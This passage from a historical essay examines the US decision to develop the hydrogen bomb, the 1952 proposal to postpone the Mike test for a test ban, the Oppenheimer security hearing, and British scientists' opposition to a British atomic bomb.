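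Even so, supporters and opponents of the bomb were each divided over secrecy. All five commissioners had told Truman that public discussion was necessary and desirable. McMahon agreed, and urged Truman to describe the Super in a speech to the United Nations, so that horror at the weapon would pressure the Soviet government to accept international control. Hans Bethe, who opposed the bomb, preferred secrecy because he feared that a public controversy would push the Soviet Union into a race. Karl Compton, who chaired the Defense Department's Research and Development Board, wanted both the bomb and secrecy.

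On 23 November, five days after the leak, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their formal opinion. They called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable" and said there was an "imperative necessity" to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible. They also said that an American decision to abstain would not stop anyone else. In their view, these considerations "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological or moral objections.

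They said less about what the bomb was for, arguing that it might deter war and would make war planning more flexible. About a week earlier, Robert LeBaron, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the AEC, had admitted to the physicist John Manley, the GAC's secretary, that military analysts had not thought deeply about how to use the Super or what it would add to fission bombs. This did not worry LeBaron, because in his experience people always found uses for a weapon once it existed.

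The Chiefs replied to the GAC at greater length on 13 January 1950. They estimated that developing one weapon to test feasibility would cost between $100 million and $200 million, which the country could afford without much disruption to other military programmes. (McMahon's figure was $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime bomb project.) A stockpile would cost more. The Chiefs also thought having the bomb would strengthen American diplomacy and reassure the public and the country's allies.

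The Chiefs answered the charge of genocide by writing that they did not intend to destroy large cities "per se", only the targets that war made necessary. This did not rule out attacking cities. They added that it was "folly" to argue about which weapon was more immoral, because war itself was immoral and the blame belonged to whoever started it. By that reasoning, an attacked country could use any weapon. Yet the Chiefs asked for less than McMahon did. According to Bundy, they wanted a clear determination to be second to none and did not ask for a crash programme.

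Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, sent the Joint Chiefs' paper directly to Truman, although Johnson sat on a committee that was supposed to advise the president on the same question. By 19 January Truman had told an aide that the paper "made a lot of sense".

### The committee of three

Truman had set up that committee in November. Its other members were Lilienthal and the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson. Lilienthal was against the Super and Johnson was for it, so the outcome depended on Acheson. The committee first met on 22 December, and the meeting went so badly that Acheson decided to deal with the other two separately.

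The president's naval aide, Robert Dennison, had suggested giving the committee a working staff of people such as Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant. Instead, its staff were officials from the three agencies, who mostly kept to their agencies' positions. The AEC's representatives kept asking what the military would use the bomb for and got slow answers. Bundy guesses that somebody wanted a safer and more controllable process than the one Dennison proposed. The staff did not study the pledge proposed by Fermi and Rabi, and there is no record that anyone asked either man to explain it further.

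Acheson himself talked to two of the opponents, Conant and his friend Oppenheimer, but they did not persuade him. An associate remembered him asking, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" The conversation so discouraged Oppenheimer that he apparently gave up a plan to appeal to Truman in person.

Acheson's question is hard to answer if the United States was to renounce the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. Bundy notes that neither Conant nor Oppenheimer ever gave solid reasons for expecting the Soviet Union to follow suit. But the question does not refute the conditional renunciation that Fermi and Rabi proposed. They wanted a pledge from both sides and expected to detect a Soviet test, so their plan did not depend on Stalin following anyone's example. Bundy found no evidence that Acheson ever considered their plan.

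Acheson received conflicting advice inside the State Department. Kennan opposed the hydrogen bomb, and Paul Nitze, who was about to succeed him as head of policy planning, supported it. Kennan did not know how many fission bombs the United States had or how powerful they were, and never asked, so he could not check the claim that existing weapons were enough. His long paper setting out his argument reached Acheson only after Truman had decided.

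The opposition was also losing its majority on the AEC. On 27 January, at a secret meeting with McMahon's committee, Smyth implied that he might now support the bomb. According to a colleague's notes, Pike said he did not know what his views were.

The committee of three met for the second and last time on 31 January. It recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, and Lilienthal reluctantly signed. Acheson wanted to say explicitly that the president was deferring any decision on production, but he removed the passage when Johnson objected. To satisfy Lilienthal, he included a general review of American military and foreign policy, which Lilienthal had hoped to use to hold up the decision. Johnson, who already had an appointment with Truman at 12:30, said that "the heat was on in the Congress", so the three men went to the White House together.

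The meeting took seven minutes. Lilienthal began to state his misgivings, but Truman cut him short and did not read the supporting analysis. Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who had probably heard the story from Acheson, later wrote that Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three nodded. "In that case," Truman said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead."

Nobody in the debate seriously disputed that the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. The commissioners had told Truman so in November, and Smyth had conceded it to Strauss. The opponents disputed whether a Soviet hydrogen bomb would leave the United States much worse off, since it already had a large stock of fission bombs. Truman took for granted that it would when he asked whether the Russians could build one.

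That afternoon Lilienthal broke the news to the GAC, which happened to be meeting. He wrote in his diary that it was "like a funeral party", especially when he told the members they still could not speak publicly. Some asked whether they should resign, and he urged them to stay.

### Approval as research

Truman ordered the AEC to find out whether the bomb would work, and said in his announcement that it would "continue" its work. Lilienthal had suggested this wording, possibly to protect the agency from the charge that it had neglected the Super. The wording also suited the bomb's supporters. LeBaron had complained in November that he could not understand the fuss about speeding up an existing programme. *The New York Times* put the decision more bluntly in its headline, "TRUMAN ORDERS HYDROGEN BOMB BUILT".

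The political scientist Warner Schilling argued in *The H-Bomb Decision: How to Decide without Actually Choosing* (1961) that Truman took the smallest step that would meet the pressure on him while closing off as few later options as possible. The supporters got their programme without a commitment to production, and the opponents got a policy review. Nobody had to settle what the bomb was for or how it should fit with the rest of American defence.

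In Schilling's account, a president might approve a weapon that troubled him because finding out whether it works sounds prudent and refusing to find out sounds like wilful ignorance. But approving research was harder to reverse than it looked, because a president who changed his mind would have to stop a project with its own staff, budget and supporters in Congress. Smyth had warned Truman that a negative decision "is more easily reversed" than a decision to go ahead at full speed, since a president who refused could reconsider the following year and lose only time.

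Strauss took the opposite view. He argued that if Truman publicly renounced the Super and later changed his mind during a crisis, the Soviet government might take the change as a sign of hostile intent. This was a reasonable worry about a public renunciation. A quiet postponement would have avoided it, but the commissioners doubted that anyone could keep a negative decision secret.

Truman's advisers asked whether a programme to determine the hydrogen bomb's feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" about what to do if a test succeeded. *NSC 68* (1950), the National Security Council policy review that came out of the January decision, quotes this question from the report that proposed the review. Acheson recognised that a successful test would create strong pressure to make the weapon.

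Truman's order already went beyond research. William Foster, the Acting Secretary of Defense, later reminded colleagues in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the president's letter of 31 January had also called for simultaneous work on the necessary ordnance and the means of carrying the bomb. The government did not yet need an aircraft to deliver the bomb if it only wanted to know whether deuterium would ignite.

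### The March order and Klaus Fuchs

The distinction between research and production lasted less than six weeks. On 10 March 1950, Truman secretly approved preparations for producing the bomb, before scientists had established whether they could build one. The committee of three had again sent him a report, according to the document list in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. Galison and Bernstein judge that Truman's order virtually committed the country to mass production if the weapon proved possible.

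Galison and Bernstein found that Truman learned of Klaus Fuchs's espionage on 1 February, the day after he announced his approval of the hydrogen bomb. People often say that Fuchs's exposure drove the approval, because the two events came so close together. Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, had worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, attended the 1946 conference on the Super, and passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

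Accounts differ on when Truman's advisers learned about Fuchs. The physicist Herbert York wrote in *The Advisors* that Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal all knew on 31 January, before the announcement. Galison and Bernstein found no evidence from the time for this and considerable evidence against it. Lilienthal's diary seems to contradict York's claim about him. On 2 February, when Strauss told him the news, he wrote, "The roof fell in today." Bundy dates Fuchs's confession to four days before Truman's decision but thinks it came too late to affect the outcome. He adds that it would have carried much more weight if Truman had been leaning against the bomb.

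The Fuchs case mattered more in March. Strauss told FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that it would strengthen the president's hand and make other scientists more careful about what they said in public. Senator Millard Tydings claimed that Fuchs had saved the Soviet programme a year or more. Oppenheimer was sceptical, because there was very little useful information about the Super to steal in 1946. He told officials on 27 February that the Soviets "were marvelous indeed" if they had made progress from what Fuchs gave them.

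The March order had another cause besides Fuchs. In February a military study had given a bleak assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve in a war with the Soviet Union. The historian David Rosenberg treats such studies as central to Truman's decisions. They were directly relevant to the GAC's argument that fission bombs were enough.

### Weighing the explanations

Fear of the Soviet Union is the simplest explanation for Truman's decision, and the one he gave, but it is incomplete. The fear was certainly necessary, since work on the Super had barely moved before the Soviet test. But everyone in the debate shared it, including the GAC. Conant opposed the Super partly because he thought it was the wrong answer to the Soviet threat and would distract the country from conscription and stronger conventional forces. Fear explains why Truman wanted to do something, but choosing the hydrogen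 bomb required a further argument. The Joint Chiefs gave him one that was easy to grasp, and he found it convincing.

Domestic politics also favored approval. In January McMahon told Truman that at least one Democrat on his committee was threatening to "sound off on the floor" of Congress if the president did not approve the project. Acheson was already under attack for supposedly losing China to the Communists. Bundy thinks no president could have avoided severe political damage if he had renounced the bomb and the Soviet Union had then appeared to build one first. Yet Truman resented the threats and told McMahon that silence was the best policy. Political pressure explains the timing of Truman's decision at least as well as the decision itself, since he wanted to act before the public argument grew.

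Public opinion constrained Truman less than this suggests. Members of the House of Representatives cheered his announcement, and a Gallup poll taken between 28 January and 2 February found 73 per cent in favour of the bomb and 18 per cent against. But in the same poll, about half wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, after several weeks of open debate, 68 per cent wanted to seek international control before going ahead and 23 per cent did not, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. Truman could not have seen either result before he decided, but they suggest that offering to negotiate with Moscow would have been less dangerous politically than flatly refusing to build the bomb.

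Recent work on Truman makes it harder to attribute the decision to enthusiasm for nuclear weapons. Alex Wellerstein's book *The Most Awful Responsibility* concludes that Truman may have been "the most important anti-nuclear president of the twentieth century", according to a review by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History (2026). The reviewer found the book's treatment of 1945 to 1950 solid but brisker than the rest. The Cipher Brief's review, *The Burden of the Bomb*, reads the book as showing that domestic politics and fear of a Soviet lead ultimately drove the hydrogen bomb decision. If Wellerstein is right, those pressures were strong enough to lead a president who disliked nuclear weapons to approve the hydrogen bomb.

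Ken Young and Schilling offer another explanation in *Super Bomb* (2019), which draws on interviews Schilling conducted in the 1950s. They trace the conflict to the separate interests of the AEC, Los Alamos, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House, and see it as partly a proxy fight over strategic bombing. This explanation fits the military, which declared the weapon essential before working out what to do with it. It fits the AEC less well, because most of its commissioners voted against the Super even though it would have brought the agency more money and new reactors.

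Many opponents blamed secrecy for the decision. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, implied that an open discussion might have reversed it, and Conant and the rest of the GAC agreed. Open discussion seems unlikely to have led Truman to renounce the bomb, given how popular his announcement was. The greater effect of secrecy was probably to narrow his options. Few people knew enough to question the military's case, and those who did could not look for allies outside the government. The wish to stay ahead of public debate also forced a decision in January, when the staff work was still thin.

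Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, building the bomb or letting the Soviet Union have it alone. But he objects that nobody offered the president anything in between, such as a ban on thermonuclear tests that each side could monitor from its own territory. Yet the AEC had attached the GAC's advice to its memorandum of 9 November, so Truman had Fermi and Rabi's version of this idea for nearly three months. The committee of three and its staff never developed it into a proposal.

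## The 1952 proposal to postpone the first test, and whether restraint could have worked

In the spring of 1952, a second group of advisers revived the idea behind Fermi and Rabi's pledge, that two countries could give up the hydrogen bomb and rely on detecting each other's tests. By then the United States had a new design that looked likely to work. The GAC had considered an earlier one, the Super, whose rapid failure Hirsch and Mathews (1990) describe in *The H-Bomb*. Within months of Truman's order, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett found that igniting the Super would take far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that even if some of the deuterium ignited, the reaction would probably lose more heat than it produced and die out.

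Early in 1951 Ulam suggested using a fission bomb to compress the deuterium, and Teller proposed compressing it with the bomb's radiation instead of its shock wave. Compressed deuterium loses energy more slowly, so the reaction could sustain itself without large amounts of tritium. Hans Bethe wrote in May 1952 that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". The GAC's technical doubts had therefore been better founded than its members knew, but the new design resolved them. Fermi, Rabi and Bethe were now working on the hydrogen bomb at least part of the time. Los Alamos planned a full test, code-named Mike, for November 1952, and Teller wanted it four to six months sooner.

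### The Panel of Consultants on Disarmament

Acheson had convened a State Department panel on long-term arms control. Its members were Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles (the deputy director of the CIA), John Dickey (the president of Dartmouth College) and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. McGeorge Bundy, then at Harvard, became its executive secretary, so he took part in some of the events he later described in his essay on the hydrogen bomb.

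Bush raised the idea of a test ban on 6 May, though only as an illustration, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). The United States would tell the Soviet government that it would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. Americans would then learn, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether Soviet leaders kept their word. Dulles suggested that each side could either open a single factory to United Nations inspectors or invite the other to watch its next atomic test.

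The panel then made a serious case for Bush's idea in an undated memorandum on the timing of the test. As Galison and Bernstein summarise its reasoning, nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without full-scale tests, so a ban on testing would stop the weapon, and the United States would be safer without it. The panel thought an agreement might still be possible before the first test. Afterwards, the Soviet government would be promising to stay behind a country that already had a working design. The panel recommended postponing the test in the hope that this would lead to conditional renunciation.

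The evidence that such a ban could be verified had improved since 1949. Bush, who had chaired the group that reviewed the fallout from the first Soviet atomic test, testified in 1954 that the debris had revealed that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb and had also provided "a considerable amount of evidence as to the type of bomb". In 1953 a committee under Bethe concluded from fallout that a new Soviet bomb, although partly thermonuclear, was not a true hydrogen bomb. Bush called a test ban "self-policing", because any violation would be known at once. Neither the ban nor Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have revealed secret design work.

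A ban would also have needed a careful definition. The booster that the GAC favoured relied on fusion, and the United States had tested the principle in 1951, so a ban on every explosion involving fusion would have stopped that work. The two governments could have allowed it by banning only large hydrogen bombs, but they would then have had to agree on which devices the ban covered.

### Why officials rejected it

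John Ferguson, of the State Department's policy planning staff, objected as soon as Bush raised the idea. The United States had told the world that no disarmament agreement could work unless countries first disclosed their weapons and let others verify the disclosures. Ferguson thought that offering an agreement without inspectors would lead many people to conclude that inspection was unnecessary. That would have weakened the American negotiating position. But the purpose of inspectors is to detect cheating, and governments could have detected violations of this agreement from outside the country.

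Not all of the panel's advisers agreed with it. In June, a visiting specialist on the Soviet Union told the panel that he saw no reason to delay new and larger weapons, since the Soviet Union would clearly go ahead with them anyway. Bundy (1952) enclosed the minutes of that meeting in *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, left the witnesses anonymous, and noted that the panel also heard a different view. The specialist thought that "events are more important than proposals" and that Soviet leaders would bargain seriously about weapons only once Western strength and the facts of physics had persuaded them that control was in their own interest. On this view, cancelling a test would remove one of the few things that might persuade them.

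The members also disagreed about atomic weapons. Some thought large stockpiles would eventually frighten a government into striking first. One member asked whether the bombs might be the only sufficient deterrent to war, and another asked whether the United States would have intervened in Korea without them.

In September, Lay (1952) recorded in *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* that Truman's established procedure was to seek advice from the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the AEC's chairman before deciding on major production goals, deployment or use of nuclear weapons. The panel therefore needed a sponsor among those three officials, and Acheson was the natural choice. That month, Acheson's officials for United Nations affairs urged him to protect the "unusually favorable position" that the United States held in the disarmament talks, and to do nothing that might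 affect it without the most careful study. Meanwhile, Oppenheimer told another State Department official that the panel did not expect to deliver its report until after the New Year, two months after the test.

Bush had already taken the case to Acheson. According to Bundy's essay in The New York Review of Books, Acheson would not try to change a plan that had so much technical success and political support. Bundy admired Bush's effort but thought Acheson was almost surely right that nobody could stop the test by then. Military leaders also wanted the weapon. Even Smyth, who had voted against the Super in 1949, was now working out how to use the test for psychological effect.

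Bundy found that nobody asked Truman to delay Mike for the sake of a ban. Acheson, who had asked for the panel's help, declined to pass on its advice. The advice never reached Truman, so strictly speaking he did not overrule the panel.

Truman did hear a different argument for delay. The test was due three days before the presidential election, and some officials wanted to keep it out of the campaign. According to Bundy, Truman took the suggestion as an attempt to let politics affect national security. Galison and Bernstein write instead that he did try for a short delay, but gave up when the AEC's advisers concluded that even that would be too wasteful.

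The test went ahead on 1 November 1952, local time, at Eniwetok in the Marshall Islands. Mike weighed about 80 tons because its liquid deuterium needed heavy refrigeration, and no aircraft could have carried it. It exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), roughly a thousand times the power of the first atomic bombs, and left a crater where the island of Elugelab had been. The AEC tried and failed to keep the news secret until after the election, but the bomb never became a campaign issue.

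### York's case that waiting was safe

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, made the most detailed argument that the United States could safely have followed the GAC's advice. He set it out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, starting from the tests that actually took place:

| Date | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 megatons | Hydrogen device, too heavy for an aircraft |
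| November 1952 | King (US) | 500 kilotons | Fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | "Joe 4" (USSR) | A few hundred kilotons | Mixed fission and fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb, suitable for an aircraft |
| November 1955 | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons | Hydrogen bomb |

York then imagined that the United States had given up the Super in early 1950 but worked hard on fission bombs, as the GAC recommended, and that the Soviet Union had ignored its restraint. The United States would still have had King, about forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Joe 4 was probably smaller than King, so in August 1953 the Soviet Union would have roughly matched the largest American bomb.

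The fallout would have shown that Joe 4 was partly thermonuclear, and York was sure that Washington would have responded with a crash programme. The actual programme took 33 months from Truman's announcement to Mike, and 33 months from August 1953 would have been the spring of 1956. York expected the work to go somewhat faster than that because computers had improved greatly, the booster tests would have supplied data, and after a Soviet success the programme would have had wider support than it did in 1950. He therefore estimated that the first American superbomb would have come between September 1955 and April 1956.

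In what York called the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested a superbomb in November 1955, at about the same time as the United States. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because turning a successful prototype into a large stock of weapons usually takes several years, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. In the case York thought most probable, the Soviet test would have come only in 1957 or 1958, because without the Mike test Soviet designers would not have known that a much better design existed. The United States would then still have tested first.

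Strauss disagreed. He later wrote that if the United States had started work on the hydrogen bomb only after a successful Soviet test, there was no reason to believe it would have had time to catch up. Bundy called this "almost surely nonsense" on technical grounds, though he thought York had underestimated the political damage to a president who had held back. Strauss's fear makes sense only if the Soviet Union could have built a decisive force of hydrogen bombs within months of its first test, and if the large American stock of fission bombs counted for little.

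York's dates are less secure than his conclusion. He assumed that theoretical work on the Super would have continued at its old slow pace, but the GAC had in effect recommended stopping it. The 33 months also depended partly on luck. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the new design "came about by a series of accidents", one of which was the choice of method for an experiment called George. In that experiment, radiation from a fission bomb heated and compressed a small amount of deuterium and tritium, and Teller built on this idea when he designed the hydrogen bomb. York described George as a response to the first Soviet atomic test. If the United States had renounced the Super, George might never have happened, and a restarted programme could have taken much longer than 33 months.

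Teller said the design followed naturally from earlier work and that a bigger effort would have found it sooner. If he was right, York's timetable is more reliable and the case that waiting was safe is stronger. If Bethe was right, the United States might have had to rely on its fission bombs for years after a Soviet success. York accepted that possibility because he thought those bombs would have been enough, with King for the few targets that needed it.

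The panel's proposal to postpone the test in 1952 was much less risky than not starting in 1950, the case York considered, because the device was nearly ready. If the Soviet government had refused a ban or broken one, the United States could presumably have tested Mike within months. It would have lost some money and some of its lead, but it would still have had the design.

### The fallout from Mike

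York's argument that restraint would have slowed the Soviet Union depends partly on what Soviet scientists learned from Mike. Hirsch and Mathews argue that they could have learned a great deal from its debris. A hydrogen bomb releases huge numbers of neutrons, and compression packs them closer together. Uranium nuclei in the bomb absorb many neutrons at once and turn into heavier isotopes and elements that barely exist in nature. American scientists discovered the elements einsteinium and fermium in Mike's debris. A competent laboratory could infer from the proportions of these products that the fuel had been highly compressed, which Bethe called "the key to the whole business".

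Bethe said in 1987 that Mike's debris could "definitely" have helped the Soviet designers. He thought the three years between Mike and the Soviet superbomb were about what a country starting from the fallout would need. He also recalled British scientists telling him in 1960 that they had got the idea of compression from Soviet fallout given to them by the United States. Oppenheimer and Bush had worried before the test that its fallout could reveal useful information. If Bethe was right, the officials who insisted on testing early gave away more useful information than Klaus Fuchs did, since Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946 with a design that did not work.

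But Hirsch and Mathews acknowledged that they had no evidence that Soviet scientists had used the debris. Later Soviet testimony suggests that the scientists had not. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow, hoping to find traces of Mike, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, said that its methods of analysis were not yet good enough to yield anything useful. Soviet designers did not arrive at compression by radiation until the spring of 1954, more than a year after Mike.

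York also made the more modest claim that Soviet scientists learned from a 10-megaton explosion that some much better design existed, even if they did not learn what it was. They could conclude this without analysing fallout. This knowledge probably encouraged them to keep looking, though nobody has shown how much time it saved them.

### What the Soviet Union would have done

York and Bundy both argued that a chance was missed, but York asked whether the United States could have held back alone, while Bundy asked why it never offered the Soviet Union a test ban. His ban would have covered only thermonuclear explosions large enough to send debris into the international atmosphere, and would have allowed theoretical research. He thought one more discussion would have led Fermi and Rabi to propose it in 1949. He did not claim that Stalin would have agreed, or that an agreement would have lasted.

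Galison and Bernstein are more cautious. They note that the twenty months between Bravo and the Soviet superbomb show the United States had been ahead, as Oppenheimer and Bush believed, and that this supports the argument that an opportunity was missed. But they do not try to work out what would have happened if the United States had held back.

Sakharov, who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb since 1948, thought Stalin would not have reciprocated. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, already understood what the weapon could do and would not have given it up. He thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness and stupidity, and pressed on either way. Sakharov was a junior scientist at the time and was guessing at the thoughts of men he did not know well. But he had no reason to defend the American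 programme, and his view matches what the panel's Soviet specialist said in 1952.

Soviet records support him on one important point. American restraint in 1949 could not have kept the Soviet Union from starting work on a hydrogen bomb, because that work had been under way for more than a year when the GAC met. German Goncharov, a physicist in the Soviet programme, reconstructed its history from archives in an account published in 1996. Soviet physicists had proposed work on a hydrogen bomb in 1946. In March 1948 Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence new material on the American Super, and by June the government had ordered an expanded effort, including a group under Igor Tamm that Sakharov joined. Later that year, Sakharov thought of the layered design that became Joe 4. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway likewise found that serious Soviet work was under way before Truman's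 decision.

The same records show that American activity did influence the Soviet programme. The 1948 expansion followed intelligence about American research, which was making little progress at the time. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered the development of two kinds of hydrogen bomb, the layered design and one that resembled the old American Super. Soviet scientists eventually abandoned the second, as the Americans had abandoned the Super. The announcement may well have hastened the order, although Soviet scientists had been working on the layered design since 1948.

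This evidence weakens the case for the unconditional renunciation that Conant's group recommended, which relied on the Soviet Union following the American example. It does less to weaken the case for a test ban, because a government can agree to a limit it would not adopt alone if the limit also holds back a stronger rival. In 1952 the Soviet Union was well behind, and a ban would have stopped the United States just before it took a long lead. But Stalin would have had to give up a weapon he was already paying for, and to trust that the Americans would not secretly prepare a test and then withdraw from the ban. Nothing in the known Soviet record suggests that he considered a ban.

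Stalin died in March 1953, four months after Mike. Even a short postponement would have left the question to his successors and to a new American president. York thought that Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were both more interested in arms control than their predecessors. Eisenhower considered a moratorium on testing in 1954, after fallout from Bravo had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. He told the National Security Council that other countries would otherwise go on thinking "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss all opposed a halt, and in June he gave way. Stalin's successors did not stop the Soviet programme either, and it tested Joe 4 five months after his death.

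The chance of an agreement in 1952 was therefore probably small. York said the same of his own best case, but he thought the chance worth taking because the benefit would have been so great. His reasoning supports the panel's proposal more strongly than the GAC's, because the panel asked the United States to risk only a delay.

### The hearing against Oppenheimer

When the Soviet Union exploded Joe 4 in August 1953, Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, felt that events had proved him right and Oppenheimer dangerously wrong. He soon sent for Oppenheimer's security files. In November William Borden, formerly Senator McMahon's chief aide, wrote a letter saying that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, based partly on his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent Oppenheimer a list of charges on 23 December, which Oppenheimer (1954) answered on 4 March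 in *Oppenheimer Replies*.

The charges against Oppenheimer also covered his past associations with Communists, but much of the hearing in the spring of 1954 dealt with his policy advice. Board members asked why he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and whether he had kept resisting it after Truman's decision. His support for delaying the Mike test became evidence against him. Bush, who had also pressed for the delay, told the board that the United States had made "a grave error" in conducting the test without first seeking an agreement. He and Conant both denounced charging a man for giving unwelcome advice.

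Galison and Bernstein found that all eight witnesses who testified against Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. But five other supporters testified for him, including Gordon Dean and Karl Compton, so the bomb's advocates did not act as a bloc. Teller said that with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945, the country could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier. He added that he would like to see America's vital interests in hands "which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

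The three-member board found Oppenheimer loyal, but in May it voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to doubt whether he should be employed again. Gordon Gray, the chairman, accepted that opposing the bomb was not in itself an offence, but he wanted anyone who advised on such matters to have "a genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive capabilities. An adviser with that conviction could hardly recommend forgoing a powerful weapon. Bundy observed that Eisenhower would not have met Gray's standard.

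The AEC's commissioners upheld the result at the end of June by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting, but gave different reasons. The majority wrote that Oppenheimer had been entitled to his view in the 1949 debate, and based their decision on his associations and what they called defects in his character. By then the AEC had published the 992-page transcript. The Federation of American Scientists reported in its newsletter that two members of Congress thought the hearing should have been public if the transcript was going to be published.

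Future advisers had little reason to be reassured by the commissioners' distinction. The government had questioned Oppenheimer for weeks about recommendations it had asked him to make, and he then lost his access to secret information and his role as an adviser. He died in 1967. In December 2022, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the AEC had followed an unfair process.

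## The British scientists who opposed a British atomic bomb

Britain argued about the ordinary fission bomb four years before the GAC discussed the Super. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Clement Attlee's Labour government, which took office in July 1945, had to decide whether Britain should build its own bomb. In August Attlee appointed an Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy, chaired by Sir John Anderson, who had been Winston Churchill's minister for the bomb. According to the Royal Society's catalogue entry, *Advisory Committee On Atomic Energy (ACAE)*, the committee's terms of reference were to advise on developing atomic energy "for military or industrial purposes" and to make proposals on its international treatment.

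One member, the physicist Patrick Blackett, opposed a British bomb. He was a former naval officer who had run operational research for the Admiralty during the war, so he knew more about military planning than most academic physicists.

### Blackett's paper of 1945

Blackett showed a draft of his argument to colleagues in October 1945. One of them found it "unduly provocative" and advised him to water it down, according to the Royal Society's *2 letters of comment on the draft of Blackett's paper*. He finished the paper in November under the title *Atomic Energy. An immediate policy for Great Britain*. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, printed it in *Independence and Deterrence* in 1974.

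Blackett argued mainly that making atomic bombs, or getting them from the United States, would reduce Britain's security in the long run. The work would take scientists and engineers away from rebuilding the economy. It would also make the Soviet Union more suspicious while the United Nations was trying to bring atomic energy under international control. He still wanted Britain to develop atomic energy for industry.

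Blackett later published a fuller military argument in *Fear, War, and the Bomb*, which Physics Today describes as "the public expression of his objections". Using American data on the wartime bombing of Germany and Japan, he concluded that a decisive result against the Soviet Union would take thousands of atomic bombs. In *Letters on Blackett's book*, the journalist Torrey (1949) pointed out that William Laurence of *The New York Times* thought fifty would be enough. The two estimates imply very different policies, and nobody could test either one by experiment.

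British officials expected a reactor and separation plant costing about £20 million to produce enough plutonium for fifteen bombs a year, and the Chiefs of Staff wanted 200 bombs by 1957. If Blackett was right, 200 bombs would not come close to deciding a war with the Soviet Union. Britain was much easier to destroy. An Admiralty study of September 1945 estimated that an enemy could build 500 bombs in ten years of peace, and that 50 of them could knock out Britain as a military base overnight. Britain therefore had more to lose from atomic war than the Soviet Union did, much as Oppenheimer later said of the United States.

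The weakness in this argument is that a country can deter a war it could not win. The damage from fifty bombs on Soviet cities might have outweighed anything the Soviet government could gain in Britain. Giving up the bomb also would not have made Britain less vulnerable if the Soviet Union built one anyway.

Attlee did not reply to these points. He commented that Blackett was a distinguished scientist but a layman in political and military matters. Yet Attlee had given the committee a remit that covered military uses and international policy, so Blackett had been asked for a view on both. Attlee had also told the House of Commons on 24 October that appointing the committee showed the government's desire "to give due weight to the views of scientists" (Hansard, 1945).

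Other politicians were less patient with scientists who gave political advice. After reports that some atomic scientists were threatening to publish what they knew, Churchill, now Leader of the Opposition, complained of "attempts to rule the world by experts". Time reported that Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, sided with him. In November a member of parliament asked why Attlee was taking diplomats and service chiefs, but no scientists, to discuss the bomb with Truman. Attlee answered that the physicist John Cockcroft would be available in Washington (Hansard, 1945).

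Blackett was the only dissenter on his committee, so in 1945 the government rejected one member's view rather than overruling its advisory body. Its military advisers disagreed with him too. In July 1946 the Chiefs of Staff formally recommended that Britain acquire atomic weapons, and the Cabinet's Defence Committee agreed.

### How ministers decided

Attlee kept atomic policy away from the full cabinet and gave it to a small group of ministers called GEN 75, which some of their colleagues may not have known existed. He was concerned about the danger. In a memorandum of 28 August 1945, quoted in The National Archives' *‘Only a bold course can save civilisation’*, he wrote that "only a bold course can save civilisation", and he pressed Truman for talks on international control.

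GEN 75 approved the programme in stages. None was officially a decision to make a bomb, but each made the next look more natural. GEN 75 endorsed a research establishment in the autumn of 1945 and, on 18 December, a reactor to make plutonium, to be built "with the highest urgency and importance". In October 1946 it considered a plant to enrich uranium, which would cost £30 million to £40 million.

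Michael Perrin, an official at the October meeting, recalled that ministers were about to reject the enrichment plant because of its cost when Bevin arrived late. Bevin said he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked at by an American secretary of state, as James Byrnes had just talked at him. He said Britain had to have "this thing", whatever it cost, with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The committee approved the plant.

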